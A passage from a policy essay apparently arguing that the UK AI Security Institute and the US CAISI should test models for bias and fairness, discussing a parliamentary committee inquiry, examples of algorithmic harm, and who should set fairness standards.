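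Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) object in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator might also lack the specialist knowledge that healthcare or legal services require. The government's reply was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments". However, AISI had no power to block a model under its old name either, so the recast did not create the gap the committee described.

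The natural defence of AISI's narrower remit is that a small institute should do what no regulator can. Many real cases of AI-related harm support this. Testing a frontier model would not have uncovered either of two faults that Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, described to the committee. The first was in a government system for finding people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, they had not left for good. Some had come home across the Irish land border, which the travel data missed. The second was in Uber Eats' software, which failed to recognise a driver's face, so he could not log on to work.

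But if a general-purpose model gives worse careers advice to poorer teenagers, every school that uses it gets the same fault, and a regulator would have to discover it through individual complaints. AISI could test for it once, before release, with a few thousand text prompts and no laboratory.

AISI has also done work that others could do. Its persuasion study used commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and its companionship trial used Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. A well-funded university could have run both. The studies were worth doing, but they show that a minister's choice, rather than AISI's special access, determines what it studies and what it leaves out.

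Kyle's phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" gives a better reason for the exclusion. Fair-minded people can disagree about whether a model should give everyone the same answer, and civil servants in a technical institute have no special authority to settle the question. Parliament has given the equality commission a role in such questions, so the commission could set the standard and AISI could run the test. The commission would need money for this, and Stephenson said the government had not held the talks on future capacity that it had promised regulators.

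In the US, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center blames the national security framing for pushing civil rights aside. He told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The secrecy he complains of is real, but the administration dropped the fairness work because it disliked that work, and the dates don't support blaming secrecy. NIST rewrote its partners' terms in March 2025, when the institute still had "safety" in its name and more than a year before the White House stopped CAISI's reports.

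Scarce resources are also a weaker defence for CAISI than for AISI. Despite its small budget, CAISI has counted Communist Party talking points in the output of Chinese models that any university could download. It can evidently test a model for political bias when the administration wants the results.
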